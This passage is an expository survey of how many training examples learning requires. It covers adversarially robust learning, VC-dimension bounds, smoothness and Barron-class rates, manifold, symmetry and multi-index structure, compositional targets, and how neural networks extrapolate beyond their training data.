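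Self-training needs more unlabelled inputs when some of them are irrelevant. If only a share α of the inputs belongs to either class and the rest are noise, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs as it would without the noise. When half the inputs are irrelevant, it needs twice as many relevant ones and must therefore collect four times as many in total.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) found that robust learning in a bell-curve model can be almost as easy as ordinary learning if unlabelled data are plentiful. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) also tested the idea on CIFAR-10, where unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images gave. Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 unlabelled images to a collection of photographed house numbers and raised robust accuracy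 by 4 to 10 percentage points. Restoring the true labels raised it by at most one more point.

These results make sense under the constant-in-the-ball definition, which requires correct answers on natural inputs and stable answers around them. A learner can check stability without labels, but under the exact definition a stable answer can still be wrong.

### Robust learning for general classes of functions

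The bell-curve model covers one particular distribution. For results that hold under any distribution, theorists use the VC dimension, v, of a class of yes-or-no functions, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers on inputs with d coordinates have a VC dimension of d + 1. If some function in the class is always right, a number of examples proportional to v/ε is enough for an average error of ε, apart from a term for the chance of an unlucky sample.

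Montasser and colleagues showed that robust learning is possible for every class with a finite VC dimension, but sometimes only if the learner may return a function outside the class. Their counterexample is a class of VC dimension 1, built from 3m points whose surrounding balls don't overlap. Each function in the class outputs "yes" everywhere except at m points, one in each of m of the 3m balls, where it outputs "no". No two functions output "no" at the same point.

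Now suppose that "yes" is always right and that the natural inputs are the 2m points around which one of these functions, the target, has no flaws. A learner that sees m examples is shown some of these points, but the examples don't distinguish the rest from the points that never occur. If the learner must return a function from the class, about half of that function's flaws are likely to lie near natural points the learner hasn't seen, for a robust error of about a quarter. Montasser and colleagues combined such classes for every m into one that no learner of this kind can learn robustly from any number of examples. Yet a majority vote among any three of the functions makes no mistakes, because wherever one has a flaw, the other two are right.

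Their general method also takes a vote, but the number of examples in their guarantee can grow exponentially with v. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, removed that growth by proving that a number proportional to v/ε is enough for robust learning too. This holds for any distribution and any choice of balls, provided that some function in the class has zero robust error. In the worst case over distributions, constant-in-the-ball robustness therefore needs no more examples than ordinary accuracy, up to a constant factor.

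Hanneke and Shaeiri train a classifier on each subset of the examples, choosing one that makes no mistakes in the balls around the examples in that subset, and then take a vote among the classifiers. In a short proof, they leave out one of the m examples, form the vote from the rest, and check whether it makes a mistake in the ball around the omitted example. They repeat this for every example, let q be the number of failures, and mark one misclassified point for each failure.

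At a marked point, at least half of the classifiers trained without that example are wrong. They make up at least a quarter of the classifiers trained on all subsets of the m examples. A short count then shows that at least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the marked points. But a classifier is never wrong in the balls around its own training examples, so each such subset must omit every example whose marked point its classifier gets wrong. For any one pattern of mistakes, at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets do that. Once q is larger than v, a class of VC dimension v allows at most (eq/v)^v patterns, where e is about 2.718, so

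1/16 ≤ (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5).

This is impossible once q exceeds 60v. The vote therefore fails on at most 60v of the m omitted examples, and its expected robust error on new inputs is at most about 60v/m. For linear classifiers with 3,072 input dimensions, about 18 million examples are enough to guarantee an expected robust error of at most 1%.

The bell-curve result is consistent with this theorem. Ordinary learning takes one example in that model, compared with a number proportional to d for the worst distribution. Requiring robustness raises the one example to roughly √d, which is still below d.

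Robust learning in general requires extra computation. Montasser proves that for some classes a learner must carry out up to 2^(v+1) − 1 rounds of robust training, however many examples it has. For linear classifiers and many other natural classes, a number of rounds polynomial in v is enough. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives classes for which a learner that must be right on nearly all points of each ball, instead of all of them, needs no more examples than ordinary learning.

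### When nearby inputs have labels of their own

Under the constant-in-the-ball definition, the label of a natural input is also the label of everything in its ball. The exact definition doesn't guarantee this, so the number of examples needed can become exponential again. The proofs mostly concern strings of n bits and an adversary who may flip up to ρ bits.

Diochnos and colleagues start from two targets that are hard to tell apart. One outputs "yes" if the first 29 bits are all 1, and the other also requires the 30th bit to be 1. They disagree on about one random string in a billion, so a million random examples will almost certainly fit both, and the learner may be wrong on every string where they disagree.

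A small set of errors has a negligible effect on the average error, but in high dimensions almost every input is close to one of them. If a classifier errs on one in a million strings of 10,000 bits, an adversary who flips at most 415 bits can turn 99% of strings into errors, wherever the original errors are. Networks trained to separate two concentric spheres show a similar effect in experiments. An adversary who can flip 1,000 bits can do the same with any set of errors whose probability is above about 10^-62, and a learner may need more than 10^59 examples to rule out a set that large. In general, if the adversary can flip ρ of n bits, the required number of examples is at least 2^(Ω(ρ²/n)), where Ω hides a constant.

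The proof assumes that small sets expand in this way under the input distribution, and that the class contains functions that differ only on exponentially small sets. Uniformly random strings and bell-curve distributions satisfy the first assumption, but nobody knows how far photographs do. For linear classifiers through the origin with bell-curve inputs, the result applies to at least half of all possible targets, whereas the bump theorems apply only to a few contrived ones.

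The bound is useful only when ρ is larger than about √n, which is 100 flips for 10,000 bits. Gourdeau and colleagues found a stronger bound for monotone conjunctions, rules that give the label "yes" when every bit in a chosen group is 1. They take two such rules whose groups have 2ρ bits each and don't overlap. For ρ = 20, a random string satisfies a given rule with probability 2^-40, so 100 billion examples have about an 83% chance of all being labelled "no" under both rules. The learner then can't determine which rule is the target.

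The adversary can easily reach the strings on which the rules differ. In a typical random string, half of the 40 bits in a group are already 1, and the adversary can often set the rest with up to 20 flips. In about half of all strings, it can satisfy the second rule without satisfying the first. Any classifier must therefore have a robust error of at least about a quarter against one of the two rules. For long enough strings, this gives a lower bound of 2^(κρ) examples for any κ below 2, whereas a number proportional to n is enough without an adversary.

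If ρ is log₂ n, then 2^(κρ) equals n^κ, which is polynomial. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that a polynomial number of examples is enough against about log n flips for decision lists, which are ordered lists of if-then rules that each test at most a fixed number of bits. They assume that strings differing in one bit have similar probabilities. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) therefore places the threshold for decision lists at a number of flips proportional to log n. The polynomial can still be far too large for practical use, because the exponent of n in the general proof is in the dozens even for rules that test a single bit.

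The assumption about probabilities is essential. Gourdeau shows that if the distribution can be anything, exact-in-the-ball learning is impossible for every nontrivial class, even when the adversary can flip only one bit. The distribution may never produce the strings next to the natural strings, so even unlimited examples may not reveal their labels.

A learner could instead ask for the labels of chosen strings near the training examples. Gourdeau proves that for conjunctions under the uniform distribution, the number of labels needed still grows exponentially with ρ. The learner does better if it can submit its current classifier and receive a counterexample from a ball around a training example whenever one exists. Many classes, including conjunctions and linear classifiers on bit strings, can then be learned robustly under any distribution, provided that the ball contains every string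 the adversary can reach. If the ball is smaller than that, robust learning under arbitrary distributions is again impossible for a wide range of classes.

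## Proofs that structure in the target function lowers the count

The exponential lower bounds so far all use targets that agree on the examples and differ somewhere else. An assumption about the target helps if it rules out such targets or limits how much they can differ. Theorists have proposed several such assumptions. Most of them greatly reduce the number of examples needed for a small average error, but few substantially reduce the number needed for a small uniform error.

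### Smoothness

Suppose the target has s derivatives, all of them bounded, and each label contains some random noise. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone worked out how fast the best possible method can learn such a target. Jacot, Choi and Wen (2024), in *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, express the rate as a number of examples. To reach a root-mean-square error of ε, a learner needs about

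ε^(−(2 + d/s)).

The formula comes from a different count of cells, multiplied by the number of examples each cell needs. On a cell of side h, a polynomial of degree s − 1 can match the target to within about h^s, so cells of side ε^(1/s) keep the error near ε. The cube contains ε^(−d/s) of them. Averaging k noisy labels reduces the noise by a factor of about √k, so each cell needs about ε^(−2) examples.

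For ε = 0.1, a target with 20 inputs and one derivative takes about 10^22 examples. With 20 derivatives, the count falls to 10^3. If the target has only one derivative but depends on three of its 20 inputs, the count is 10^5. The learner must also find which three inputs matter, but this adds little to the count because there are only 1,140 possibilities.

The figure of 10^3 leaves out a constant that depends on d and s. A polynomial of degree 19 in 20 variables has about 69 billion coefficients, so the method just described would need far more than 1,000 examples. Many targets also aren't that smooth. A ReLU network has kinks where its linear pieces meet, so it doesn't have a continuous first derivative. For a colour image with 3,072 numbers, the target would need 3,072 derivatives to bring d/s down to 1.

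Smoothness helps reduce the uniform error. A bump of width w with s bounded derivatives can rise only to about w^s, so a narrow bump can't be tall. *L^p sampling numbers for the Fourier-analytic Barron space* (Voigtlaender, 2022) reviews the classical result for m exact labels. If the derivatives are bounded everywhere, the largest error and the average error both fall as m^(−s/d). If they are bounded only in root mean square, a narrow bump can be taller, and the largest error falls more slowly, as m^(−(s/d − 1/2)). With s = d = 20 and constants ignored, reducing the largest error to 0.1 then takes 100 examples instead of 10.

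### Barron functions

In 1993 Andrew Barron proposed a class of functions that shallow networks can approximate well in any number of dimensions. Its definition treats a function as a sum of waves, each with its own direction, frequency and amplitude. If F(ξ) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency ξ, a function belongs to the class with smoothness s when

∫ (1 + |ξ|)^s · |F(ξ)| dξ ≤ 1.

Suppose the target function is a sum of waves whose total amplitude is limited, with high frequencies counting more toward the limit. The function is then a weighted average of waves. If we draw N waves at random, in proportion to their amplitudes, and average them, the typical error is about 1/√N, whatever the input dimension. A network with N units can approximate the function in much the same way.

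Voigtlaender worked out how many exact labels the best method needs. With m labels, its root-mean-square error falls as m^(−(1/2 + s/d)) and its largest error as m^(−s/d), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 20, s = 1 and a target error of ε = 0.1, these rates give about 66 labels for the root-mean-square error and 10^20 for the largest error.

Both rates come from a bump between the examples. Squeezing a bump to width w multiplies the frequencies of its waves by 1/w but leaves their total amplitude unchanged, so a bump in the class can be at most about w^s tall. With m examples, some empty cell has a side of about m^(−1/d), so the bump inside it can have height m^(−s/d). The bump fills about 1/m of the cube, so its root-mean-square size is smaller by a further factor of m^(−1/2).

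With noisy labels, the number of examples needed for a small average error is still manageable. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, prove that the squared error of the best method falls as n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s)) with n examples, up to logarithmic factors, and that deep ReLU networks achieve this. In the same case as before, that gives about 6,600 examples, compared with 10^22 for an arbitrary target with one derivative. Ma and Yang assume that training finds the network with the smallest squared error on the examples. All of these counts also omit constants. Voigtlaender didn't study how his constants depend on d, and notes that the fast rate might begin only after a number of examples that grows quickly with d.

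The learner must also choose which waves to use after seeing the labels. Voigtlaender's method uses compressed sensing, which searches a large set of waves for a small combination that fits. He proves that linear methods, including standard regression with a kernel fixed in advance, still suffer from the curse of dimensionality here, even for the root-mean-square error.

Researchers disagree about whether Barron functions escape the curse of dimensionality or are just very smooth. By Stone's formula, a target with about d/2 derivatives would also need few examples, and functions with somewhat more than d/2 derivatives do belong to the Barron class. Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, shows that some Barron functions have far fewer derivatives than that. But he also proves that all Barron functions are smooth in a different sense, which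 suits shallow networks, and concludes that the class doesn't defy the curse. This disagreement doesn't change the sample counts, but someone who wants to classify cats can't tell whether those counts apply, because nobody knows whether the right rule belongs to the class.

### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

If all the inputs lie on a smooth surface with intrinsic dimension q, q usually replaces d in Stone's formula. For a three-dimensional surface, the formula would then give 10^5 examples at ε = 0.1 and s = 1, even if each input consisted of 3,072 numbers.

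Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, ask when this assumption is enough to make ReLU networks learnable. If the surface has volume V and the distribution covers it fairly evenly, about V/ε^q random examples put nearly every point on the surface within ε of an example. The learner can then copy the label of the nearest example, and the target's Lipschitz constant limits the error.

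The number of examples is polynomial in d if q is fixed and V doesn't grow too fast, but it can still be enormous. In Kiani and colleagues' worst case, the Lipschitz constant of a network with L hidden layers grows as d^L, so the examples must be about ε/d^L apart. With one hidden layer, d = 3,072, q = 10 and ε = 0.1, this requires about 10^45 examples.

If V can grow without limit, a low intrinsic dimension doesn't even ensure that learning is tractable. A curve has intrinsic dimension 1, but it can pass through every corner of a 30-dimensional unit cube by changing one coordinate at a time, which makes it more than a billion units long. Kiani and colleagues round off such a curve so that it bends only gently, then use parity functions as targets. A one-hidden-layer network can compute these targets on inputs from the curve, but any statistical-query algorithm needs exponentially many queries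 to learn them. As with other parities, the examples contain enough information, and the obstacle is computing time.

How gently the surface must bend for the networks to be learnable depends on d. Kiani and colleagues measure this by the reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a unique nearest point on it. Their hard curves exist when the reach grows more slowly than √d. If it grows faster than √d, the volume is at most polynomial and the networks are learnable.

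Kiani and colleagues also trained networks in both settings. When the inputs came from a ten-dimensional sphere, 1,000 examples were enough to reach a low test error, whether each input had 20 numbers or 200. When the inputs came from the winding curve, training succeeded only when the input dimension was small, even though the network received new examples at every step. They think real images probably lie between these cases, since their estimates of intrinsic dimension differ widely from one class to another.

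Even in the easy case, the guarantee applies only to inputs on the surface. If photographs of 3,072 numbers each lay on a surface of dimension 20, 3,052 independent directions would lead off it, and the labels would give no information about what happens along them. Someone who alters a photograph to fool the classifier can use any of these directions.

### Symmetry

A target is symmetric if certain changes to the input never affect the correct output. Suppose a target has 20 inputs and their order doesn't matter. With ten cells along each axis, the cube has 10^20 cells, but cells that differ only in the order of the inputs have the same label, so only 10,015,005 different cases remain. A learner that sorts the inputs first needs one example for each case. If the target also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, these examples limit the error everywhere in the cube.

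Other symmetries help much less. A 32 by 32 image can be shifted to at most 1,024 positions, counting shifts that wrap around the edges, so knowing that shifts don't affect the label reduces the number of cells only from 10^3,072 to about 10^3,069. In *Position* (2025), Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues argue that convolutional networks work mainly because each filter reads a small patch of the image, rather than because of shift symmetry.

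A continuous symmetry can reduce the dimension itself. Jacot and colleagues describe a symmetric target as a composition h(g(x)), where g has the same value for all inputs that the symmetry maps to one another. If a target with 20 inputs is unaffected by any rotation of the 20-dimensional space, it depends only on the length of the input vector. If a designer supplies g, the learner only has to find a function of one number. For one derivative and ε = 0.1, this takes about 10^3 examples instead of 10^22. But the gain depends on how many independent ways the symmetry can change the input. Rotating a photograph about its centre is only one such way, so it lowers the dimension from 3,072 to 3,071.

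If the designer doesn't know the symmetry, the network must learn g as well. Squared length is an extremely smooth function, so learning it can take few examples in principle, but whether a network does so depends on its architecture. Petrini (2023) finds in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* that shallow, fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the input space. They can do poorly when rotations, or smooth deformations of an image, don't change the label, and a kernel method may then be better. Convolutional networks are better at learning to ignore deformations.

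### A few hidden directions

In a multi-index model, the target depends only on the input's position along r directions that the learner doesn't know. A model with one direction is called a single-index model, such as the fourth power of a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs. Most of the theory assumes that the inputs follow a bell-curve distribution.

Methods with fixed features gain little from this structure. A kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training input. If the hidden direction can point anywhere, the possible targets of degree k span a space with about d^k/k! dimensions, and n functions can't cover much of that space until n is comparable to d^k/k!. Such methods therefore need on the order of d^k examples. For d = 1,000 and k = 4, d^k/k! is about 4 × 10^10. A learner that finds the direction first has to estimate only 1,000 weights and a function of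 one variable.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, prove that a two-layer network can come close to this when gradient descent trains the first layer and then the second. Early in training, each gradient step roughly multiplies a unit's weights by a matrix computed from the examples. This matrix scales the weights along the hidden directions by factors between 1/κ and 1, where κ measures how unequal those directions are. It also scales the weights along all other directions by about √(d/n), because of noise.

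A unit starts with random weights, of which only about 1/√d points along any one hidden direction. After T steps this part has size κ^(−T)/√d, and the noise has size (d/n)^(T/2). The hidden directions are stronger than the noise once

n ≥ κ² · d^(1 + 1/T).

The count grows as d² with one step and as d^(4/3) with three, and its growth approaches d with more. However, too many steps make all the units point along the strongest hidden direction, and the network loses the others. Zhang and colleagues therefore also require n to be at least about d·ln d·T²·κ^(2T), and the best number of steps grows only as √(log d).

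At moderate sizes the gain is limited. For d = 1,000 and κ = 2, ignoring constants, the two conditions together give about 4 million examples for one step, 570,000 for two and 4 million again for three. Zhang and colleagues also trained small networks on a constant multiple of x₁² + x₂²/2. The networks needed d^a examples, and the exponent a fell towards 1 as d increased.

The loss function, which scores the network's errors during training, can also change the count. A network trained with squared error in a single pass through the data learns mainly from correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs. Let ℓ be the lowest degree at which a polynomial in the hidden direction correlates with the label. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026) cites a lower bound of d^(ℓ/2) examples, or d if that is larger, for methods that use only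 such correlations. For a certain polynomial of degree four, ℓ is 4 and the bound is d². Zhang and colleagues show that a loss giving less weight to large errors can reveal the direction through quadratic terms, so about d examples can be enough. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) proves that using the same examples repeatedly also lowers the count for some single-index models.

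Damian, Lee and Bruna (2025), in *The Generative Leap*, find the best possible dependence on d for efficient algorithms. An algorithm may find the relevant directions in stages. For each stage, they take the lowest degree at which some transformation of the label correlates with a polynomial in the directions not yet found, and p is the largest of these degrees. An efficient algorithm then needs about d^(p/2) examples, or d if that is larger. They describe an algorithm that needs only about this many, and they prove the lower bound for algorithms based on low-degree polynomials, which many researchers regard as representative of efficient, noise-tolerant methods.

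For polynomials, and for ReLU networks of any fixed depth with a few hidden directions, p is at most 2, so about d examples are enough to find the directions. For a parity of r hidden coordinates (the sign of their product), p equals r, so d = 1,000 and r = 6 would require a billion examples. The difficulty largely disappears if the target also includes simpler terms that reveal the coordinates one at a time, as in the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

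Damian and colleagues prove that hard cases such as parity are rare, in the sense that if a linear transformation mixes the hidden coordinates of any fixed target, p is at most 2 for almost every transformation. But their counts omit a constant that depends on the target, and they conjecture that this constant grows exponentially with r for some targets. After finding the directions, the learner still has to learn a function of r variables, which can also take a number of examples exponential in r.

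A network needs more examples to find weak directions than strong ones. According to *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), if the influence of the i-th direction falls as i^(−γ), finding it takes about d·i^(2γ) examples. With γ = 1, finding the tenth direction takes 100 times as many examples as finding the first. A feature that rarely changes the label, such as a sign that a request is malicious, may matter a great deal to a designer, but it is likely to be among the last that a network learns.

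These theorems bound the average error, so a network that meets the bound can still be far off on unusual inputs. Suppose d = 10,000 and the learned direction has an erroneous component of 0.1 along some irrelevant direction u. This shifts the measured position of a typical input by about 0.1. If an input has the typical length of 100 but points exactly along u, the shift is 10. Such inputs almost never occur under the bell-curve distribution, but an adversary could construct one.

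### Composition of simple steps

Many rules combine a few inputs at a time, as when a program computes intermediate results from small groups of inputs and then combines them. Jacot and colleagues study targets of this form, f_L(…f₂(f₁(x))), where step i takes d_i numbers as input and has s_i derivatives. The number of examples depends on the hardest step, the one with the largest ratio d_i/s_i. If this ratio is ρ, about ε^(−(2+ρ)) examples are enough for a root-mean-square error of ε, provided the Lipschitz constants of the steps are bounded.

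In one of their examples, the first step reduces 15 numbers to three and has eight derivatives, and the second takes those three numbers and has two derivatives. The ratios are 15/8 and 3/2, so ρ is 1.875 and an error of 0.1 takes about 7,500 examples. A learner that ignored the structure would have to treat the target as a function of 15 inputs with only two derivatives, for which Stone's formula gives about 3 billion examples.

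To show that networks can exploit this structure, Jacot and colleagues treat a deep network as a chain of shallow ones. Each shallow network has a Lipschitz constant Lip_i, input and output dimensions d_i and d_(i+1), and a norm F_i that is at most half the sum of its squared weights and biases. The complexity of the whole network is

R = (Lip₁ · … · Lip_L) · Σ_i (F_i / Lip_i) · √(d_i + d_(i+1)).

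The Lipschitz constants appear because a mistake in one step grows or shrinks as it passes through the later steps. If the network fits its N training examples almost perfectly, its mean squared error on new inputs is at most about R/√N times a constant and the size of the outputs. The bound doesn't depend on how many units each shallow network has. In the paper's experiments, the bound was about ten million times too large, but it fell at roughly the same rate as the measured error as N grew.

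When training minimises the error plus a penalty proportional to R, Jacot and colleagues' theorem for networks replaces d_i with d_i + 3 and uses no ratio below 2. In the example, ρ becomes 3 and the count rises to 100,000. The theorem also assumes infinitely wide networks and a training algorithm that finds the global minimum. Finding that minimum is intractable in the worst case (NP-hard), even for shallow networks with a similar penalty. Jacot and colleagues still found that deep networks trained in the ordinary way learned composed targets at close to the predicted rates, and that shallow networks and kernel methods did worse on some of them.

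Other guarantees limit the number of parameters. They also depend on the largest number of inputs to any step, as *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) shows for fully connected networks. These guarantees usually require fewer parameters than examples, but modern networks often have more parameters than examples. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by limiting the overall size of the weights instead.

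The resulting guarantee is much weaker. Suppose a target combines 1,024 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on for ten levels, with a bounded Lipschitz constant at each step. Guarantees for networks with a limited number of parameters give a squared error of about n^(−1/2), so an error of 0.1 (0.01 when squared) takes 10^4 examples, ignoring constants. Huang and colleagues' rate is n^(−1/62), which gives 10^124. That is far fewer than the 10^1,026 examples needed without the tree structure, but still too many to be practical. They say that their rate may not be the best possible, so much of the difference could come from the proof. They also assume that training finds the network in the permitted class that best fits the examples.

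Danhofer and colleagues prove that any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time is a composition of polynomially many steps, each with only a few inputs, by rewriting the computation as a circuit of logic gates. They take this as evidence that nearly all practical targets have the structure that deep networks exploit. It also means that assuming this structure excludes very little. Even the lock that opens for only one 30-bit code is a composition of 29 two-input gates.

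Composition does limit the number of examples needed for a small average error. A circuit with 100 inputs and 1,000 two-input gates takes about 24,000 bits to describe, so the formula for finite classes shows that about 1.7 million examples are enough for 1% error. But cryptographic functions that no efficient algorithm can learn also have small circuits. Jacot and colleagues avoid this obstacle by assuming that training finds the global minimum.

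### When being right everywhere is cheap

A small average error guarantees a small error on every input if no two candidate targets can differ greatly on only a few inputs. Sparse polynomials have this property. Suppose an input is a list of d values, each +1 or −1, and the target is a sum of t terms, where each term is a coefficient times a product of some of the values. As Danhofer and colleagues report, Negahban and Shah showed in 2012 that a method based on compressed sensing can learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to t²d. With t = 10 and d = 30, t²d is 3,000, compared with about a billion possible inputs.

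If the learner also returns a polynomial with t terms, its difference from the target has at most 2t terms. When all inputs are equally likely, different products are uncorrelated, so the mean squared difference is the sum of the squared coefficients of the difference. The largest difference is at most the sum of the absolute values of those coefficients. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(2t) times the root-mean-square error. For t = 10, a root-mean-square error of 0.01 guarantees an error below 0.045 on each of the billion inputs.

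The lock doesn't contradict this, because its rule isn't sparse. Written as a polynomial, the rule has 2^30 terms, each with a coefficient of size 2^(−30). Finding a sparse polynomial can also take a lot of computation, because the number of possible products doubles with each additional input, so checking them all soon becomes impractical. The guarantee also doesn't cover an ordinary network trained on the same examples, which may not learn a sparse polynomial.

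Labels for intermediate steps can also reduce the number of examples needed to be right on every input. Danhofer and colleagues show that any efficiently computable function is learnable if there is a separate training set for each of its simple steps. Suppose the target is the parity of a secret subset of the input's 100 bits, and each example lists the running result after every bit. When a bit is 1, the running result changes only if that bit is in the subset. After 20 random examples, the chance that some bit has never been 1 is about one in 10,000. If every bit has been 1 at least once, the learner knows the subset and can compute the right answer for all 2^100 inputs.

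Danhofer and colleagues compare this to training language models on text that writes out its reasoning step by step. A designer must be able to divide the task into simple steps and label each one correctly. This is easy for arithmetic, but people who can recognise a cat usually can't list the steps they use.

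## Extrapolating beyond the region the examples cover

Structure in the target can also fix its values outside the region that the training examples cover. Without such structure, even unlimited examples from the region leave those values undetermined. A designer can take any target and add a function that is zero throughout the region and takes any values beyond it. Infinitely many such sums exist, and each fits every example perfectly. More examples from the same region would eventually reveal a bump between the old ones, but choosing among these sums requires an assumption about the target or examples from outside the region.

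### Two curves that agree on an interval

The polynomial

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5,040 + x⁹/362,880

consists of the first five terms of the Taylor series of sin x. Between −π and π, the two functions never differ by more than 0.007. At x = 3π, sin x is 0 and the polynomial is about 796.

With exact labels, a learner that considered only these two functions could tell them apart. A little noise makes this much harder, as Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) show in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the two candidates have a root-mean-square difference of D on the interval. Then for at least one of the candidates, any method chooses correctly from n examples with probability at most

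Φ(√n · D / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below z. Here D is about 0.00145. If σ is 0.1, a thousand examples allow at most a 59% chance of success, and reaching 95% takes about 51,000. Cross-validation, which tests a model on held-back examples from the same interval, can't beat this limit. A single example at x = 5 would almost certainly settle the matter, because the two functions differ there by about 1.05.

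Aguilar and colleagues trained a network to predict sin x for x between −π and π, then trained an identical one on the same values but gave it sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. Both had an error of 0.3% on the interval, measured relative to the average size of the target. Between π and 3π, the network given x had an error of 156%, while the other's error was still 0.3%. The new inputs contain the answer, so the second network only had to copy one of them. They also turn extrapolation into interpolation, because the point (cos x, sin x) goes once round a circle as x runs from −π to π, and inputs between π and 3π land on the same circle. If the polynomial had been the true target, the second network would have had an error of 99.8%.

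The form of the input had the same effect on TabPFN, a pretrained network that makes predictions from tables. Its error fell from 226% to 0.1% without any change to its weights. TimesFM, a network pretrained on time series, continued the raw values as a wave with an error of only 8.9%. But it also predicted a wave when the values came from the polynomial, so its pretraining had apparently biased it towards waves.

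The right features aren't always enough for extrapolation. The functions x² and 4^(x−1) are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and close in between, but at x = 10 they are 100 and 262,144. Taking logarithms of both the input and the output turns x² into a straight line, while 4^(x−1) needs only the logarithm of the output. Aguilar and colleagues fitted straight lines to noisy examples between 1 and 2. With the matching transformation, the error between 2 and 10 was 3.2% for x² and 12.8% for the exponential. When they replaced the line with a neural network, the error for x² rose to 83%, even with the matching transformation. Choosing both the transformation and a straight line fixes the form of the rule, so the examples are needed only to estimate the line's slope and intercept.

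### How ordinary networks continue

The parameterisation and the training method determine a network's output where the labels don't. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a formula that Domingos published in 2020, in which the network's output at a new input equals its output there before training plus a weighted sum of corrections, one for each training example. An example has a large weight if changing the parameters affects the output at its input and the output at the new input in similar ways. This can happen even when the two inputs are far apart.

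ReLU networks extrapolate in straight lines. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off at most once along any ray from the origin, so the output is linear beyond the last switch. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of very wide networks of this kind becomes nearly linear soon after the ray leaves the data. At distance t along the ray, the slope is within about 1/t of its final value. In experiments with networks of various depths, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the output just outside the training range.

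Continuing in a straight line gives the wrong output for most curved targets. If a network fitted x² perfectly up to x = 4 and then continued along the tangent, it would output 64 at x = 10 instead of 100. Xu and colleagues trained networks that failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, cosines and square roots. Their networks did well on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of the absolute values of the inputs, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

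Even a linear target requires suitable examples. Xu and colleagues prove that 2d examples are enough if they consist of d perpendicular inputs and their negatives. For the image classifier with 3,072 input numbers, that is 6,144 examples, twice as many as a learner restricted to linear functions through the origin would need. The negatives matter because a ReLU network can have different slopes in opposite directions.

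For random examples, Xu and colleagues prove that the network approaches a linear target everywhere if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin, but they don't say how many examples this takes. Every direction matters because the architecture makes the network extrapolate in straight lines, while the slope of each line depends on the examples. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one input was constant in the training examples or when some inputs never changed sign. Such examples leave out some combinations of features, and the network may extrapolate wrongly in those directions. Xu and colleagues compare this to training on photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

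Networks with tanh or sigmoid units behave differently, because each unit levels off for large inputs. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that such a network with one input approaches a constant exponentially fast as the input moves away from the data. This suits targets that also level off. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks could extrapolate the tanh function if the training range was wide enough, but did poorly on other targets. They also found that two-layer networks whose units square their input extrapolated quadratic functions well, but four-layer networks didn't, since repeated squaring produces polynomials of higher degree.

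### Matching the network to the steps of a computation

A network can extrapolate a complicated rule if its architecture already contains the rule's nonlinear steps. Graph neural networks, which take objects and the links between them as input, are the best-studied examples. A small network called a module computes a message for each link, and each object combines the messages it receives, usually by adding them. The architecture repeats this for a set number of rounds.

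The Bellman–Ford algorithm for finding shortest paths has nearly the same form. In each round, it updates the distance to a place u by looking at every neighbour v:

new distance to u = minimum over v of (distance to v + length of the link from v to u).

If two neighbours of u lie 4 and 7 kilometres from the start, and their links to u are 5 and 1 kilometres long, the sums are 9 and 8. The new distance to u is the smaller sum, 8 kilometres. A graph network's architecture already repeats the rounds and visits the neighbours, so the network only has to learn the update, whereas a fully connected network would have to learn the whole procedure.

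Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, call this match algorithmic alignment and measure it. Suppose a network has n modules and would compute the target if each module computed a particular function. If the hardest of these functions takes C examples to learn, the alignment value is nC, and a smaller value means a better match. They prove that about nC examples are enough to learn the whole target. The proof assumes that the modules are trained one at a time, each with correct labels for its own step, and that later modules don't greatly magnify earlier errors. For the sum of squared differences between all pairs of ℓ objects, the bound for a graph network is smaller than the bound for a fully connected network by a factor proportional to ℓ².

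That theorem concerns new inputs from the training distribution. According to the 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues, extrapolation also requires the function each module has to learn to be linear, because modules made of ReLU units continue linearly outside the range of the training data. In the shortest-path problem, this works if the architecture takes the minimum, since each module then only has to add two numbers. If the architecture adds up the messages instead, the modules must produce the minimum, which isn't linear. In the experiments, both kinds of network did well on graphs like those used in training, but the network with the built-in minimum had much smaller errors on graphs with new sizes, structures and link lengths.

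Xu and colleagues prove the idea for one simple task, finding the largest number of links that any object in a graph has. If the architecture takes the maximum at the end, as few as four suitably varied training graphs can be enough in theory. Training only on rings, whatever their sizes, isn't enough, because every object in a ring has exactly two links.

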